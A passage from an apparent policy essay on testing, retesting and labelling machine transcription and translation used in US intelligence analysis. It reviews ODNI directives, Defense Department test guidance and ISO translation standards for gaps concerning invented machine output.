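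Even these figures may be too high, because developers usually test translators on clean text. The testers should run recordings through the whole system and score the English output. To find the cause of the errors, they can also run the translator on the linguists' transcripts. If 90% of its translations are free of critical errors with those transcripts and 75% with the machine's, most of the critical errors come from transcription. The Department of Defense manual likewise calls for testing "each model and the combined outcomes of such models".

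The test should include the analysts who will read the system's output. Testers can give them finished transcripts and translations, some containing content known to be invented, and count how many the analysts question. The manual similarly requires an evaluation of users' ability to recognize and react to unexpected behavior.

### Repeating the test after an update

Updates can greatly raise or lower the rate of invented content. OpenAI's late-2023 update apparently removed most of the inventions that Koenecke and colleagues had found in Whisper. A new speech detector, list of names or server program can affect the rate as much as a new model, so any of these changes is a reason to retest.

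US policy makes this testing harder by pushing for speed. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). It also calls for a "wartime approach" to removing "blockers", including in test and evaluation. Lawfare quotes its reasoning that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

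A retest can fit into 30 days if the service keeps its references. Software finds the segments whose output has changed, and linguists check only those. Part of the sample should be new each time, because traffic changes and developers may tune a system to an earlier test. Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. If a vendor submits ten versions that each invent text in 1% of segments, and each is tested on a fresh sample of 300, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes with no invented text in its sample.

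A service can retest a system after a change only if it knows about the change. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, a presidential memorandum from June 2026, requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

### What must travel with the text

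An analyst who receives unreviewed output needs to know that no linguist has checked it, which models and versions produced it, where to find the original and which passages are doubtful. A short header and a few marks are enough. An invented example:

> MACHINE TRANSCRIPT AND TRANSLATION. NO LINGUIST HAS CHECKED THIS TEXT.
> Recognizer A, version 3.1. Translator B, version 7.0. Language chosen by software: Uzbek.
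> Recording 1182, 04:10 to 04:22.
> "They will bring the [unintelligible] to [name uncertain: Karim] before morning."

The version number lets a service find every affected item when it discovers a fault. The link should open the recording a few seconds before the passage, or the document at the right page and line, so that the passage is easy to check. The link works only while the service keeps the original.

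Labels tend to get lost when people copy a sentence into an email or a report. Software can attach the label and the link to each passage as well as to the document. It can also keep both when someone turns the text into a summary or, as in the 2026 ship case, a standard report.

If every item carries the same warning label, analysts will soon stop reading it. The label should change when a linguist has checked the text, and give the linguist's name and the date, much as Army translation reports once did.

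### What US rules require

Neither of the two main US standards for intelligence analysis mentions translation or machine output. Both come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies.

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as ICD 203, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain causes of uncertainty, and separate "underlying intelligence information" from their own assumptions and judgments. Machine translation makes that separation harder. When it turns a clipped word into "groceries", the analyst receives a guess as underlying information. The directive doesn't address this problem, and its age doesn't fully explain the omission, since *IC Analytic Standards* records that the director approved the standards again in June 2023.

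ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, or ICD 206, lets readers of finished analysis trace claims to their sources. It has three gaps that matter here:

- Analysts should cite the "most original source" that presents the information "in a form appropriate for use in analysis". An analyst who can't read Pashto could reasonably decide that this means the English translation, and the trail would stop there.
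- Descriptions of intelligence sources must come from the source documents. If the transcript carries no label, the analyst has no warning to pass on.
- In a crisis or a time-sensitive military operation, a product can go out without full sourcing, provided that the agency reissues it with the sourcing within 30 days. By then, a commander may have acted on it.

Citation rules are stricter for a foreign newspaper than for an intercepted phone call. Federal News Network reports that a standard signed in December 2024 covers how agencies cite open-source and commercial information, including AI services. According to Pangea Research's summary of the standard, analysts must cite AI tools in enough detail, such as the model version and the prompt, for a reader to judge what the tool contributed. The definition of AI is broad enough that it probably includes machine translation, but the standard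 doesn't cover intercepts.

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or ICD 505, comes closest to requiring a label. Recipients must know when data is "produced or substantially influenced" by the agencies' AI, unless operational or security reasons prevent it. The directive also requires ongoing or periodic testing, and traceability from input to output "to the maximum extent practicable". However, a notice that AI produced a text doesn't show whether a linguist has checked it, because a corrected machine draft and a raw one could carry the same notice.

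It is also unclear whether the directive, ICD 505, still applies in full. Its risk rules build on a 2024 memorandum, which the White House rescinded along with "associated guidance" in June 2026, but the directive also cites statutes as its authority. The new memorandum gave officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard testing methods for national security AI. It allows classified versions, so the public may never see the methods.

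Defense testing guidance also has a gap for generative systems. The Department of Defense manual defines hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", which fits an invented clause. But its December 2024 text "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types", which clearly excludes translation by a large language model. It is less clear whether Whisper is excluded, because the manual's glossary doesn't define generative AI. Whisper generates text, but it learned from labeled examples, the kind of training on which the manual concentrates. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development, which comes before the decision to let analysts use a system.

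Section 1533 of the 2026 defense authorization act, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), also requires a standard assessment framework by June 2027 and assessments of all major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year, so the assessment requirement would not cover a translation tool used only by one small unit. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes another section that requires intelligence agencies to track how well their AI performs. It also warns that models' weakness in languages other than English could lead agencies to misidentify people as threats.

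A congressional watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines, according to Eisner (2026) in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Schuler writes that CNN found no single standard across the military and intelligence agencies for verifying AI-generated information.

Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* doubts that language models can meet ICD 203 and 206, because their statements don't trace back to particular sources and may change from one run to the next. This objection is strong against asking a model who is dangerous, but weaker against translation, where each sentence should correspond to a stretch of audio that a linguist can check. If the output varies between runs, a service can store the version its analysts read. The objection applies in full,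 however, once a service separates the English from the recording.

### Translators' standards

Professional standards are written for translation that involves a human translator. ISO 17100, the international standard for translation services, requires a second person to compare the translation with the source. Its 2015 edition excludes machine output, even when somebody edits it afterward. ISO 18587, from 2017, covers that editing and requires a qualified person to edit the output in full.

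Neither standard covers unedited machine translation, so a vendor's certificate under either is not evidence about the raw output. Under ISO 17100, a second person checks a commercial translation against the source, but an intercept gets no such check when an analyst marks it "nothing to report" on the basis of machine output.

### What an invention does in each use

The same invention rate can be harmless in one use and serious in another.

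| Use | Effect of an invented passage |
|---|---|
| Search | It returns an unrelated item, or hides a relevant one by replacing the words the analyst is looking for. |
| Triage | It sends a harmless item to a linguist, or makes a threatening one look like small talk. |
| Gist | It merges with real content, and the reader can't tell which words it came from. |
| Quotation | It attributes words to a person who never said them, and later reports may repeat them. |

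The test should match how the output will be used. For search, testers can run the unit's real queries on both the machine's text and the linguists' transcripts, then compare the results. For triage, they can have one group of analysts sort items using machine translations and another sort the same items using the linguists' translations. The important result is the number of relevant items that the first group discards and the second keeps.

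A gist needs its own test even if the translation it is based on has passed, because summarizing may remove an "uncertain" mark or change "might" to "will". A linguist can compare each statement in the gist with the recording.

An acceptance test measures how often a system invents text, so it cannot show that a particular quotation is genuine. Even a system with a rate of 0.1% may have invented the sentence in question. Analysts also tend to quote striking lines, and an invented threat is more striking than most of what people say on the phone. A linguist therefore has to listen to the passage before anyone quotes it.
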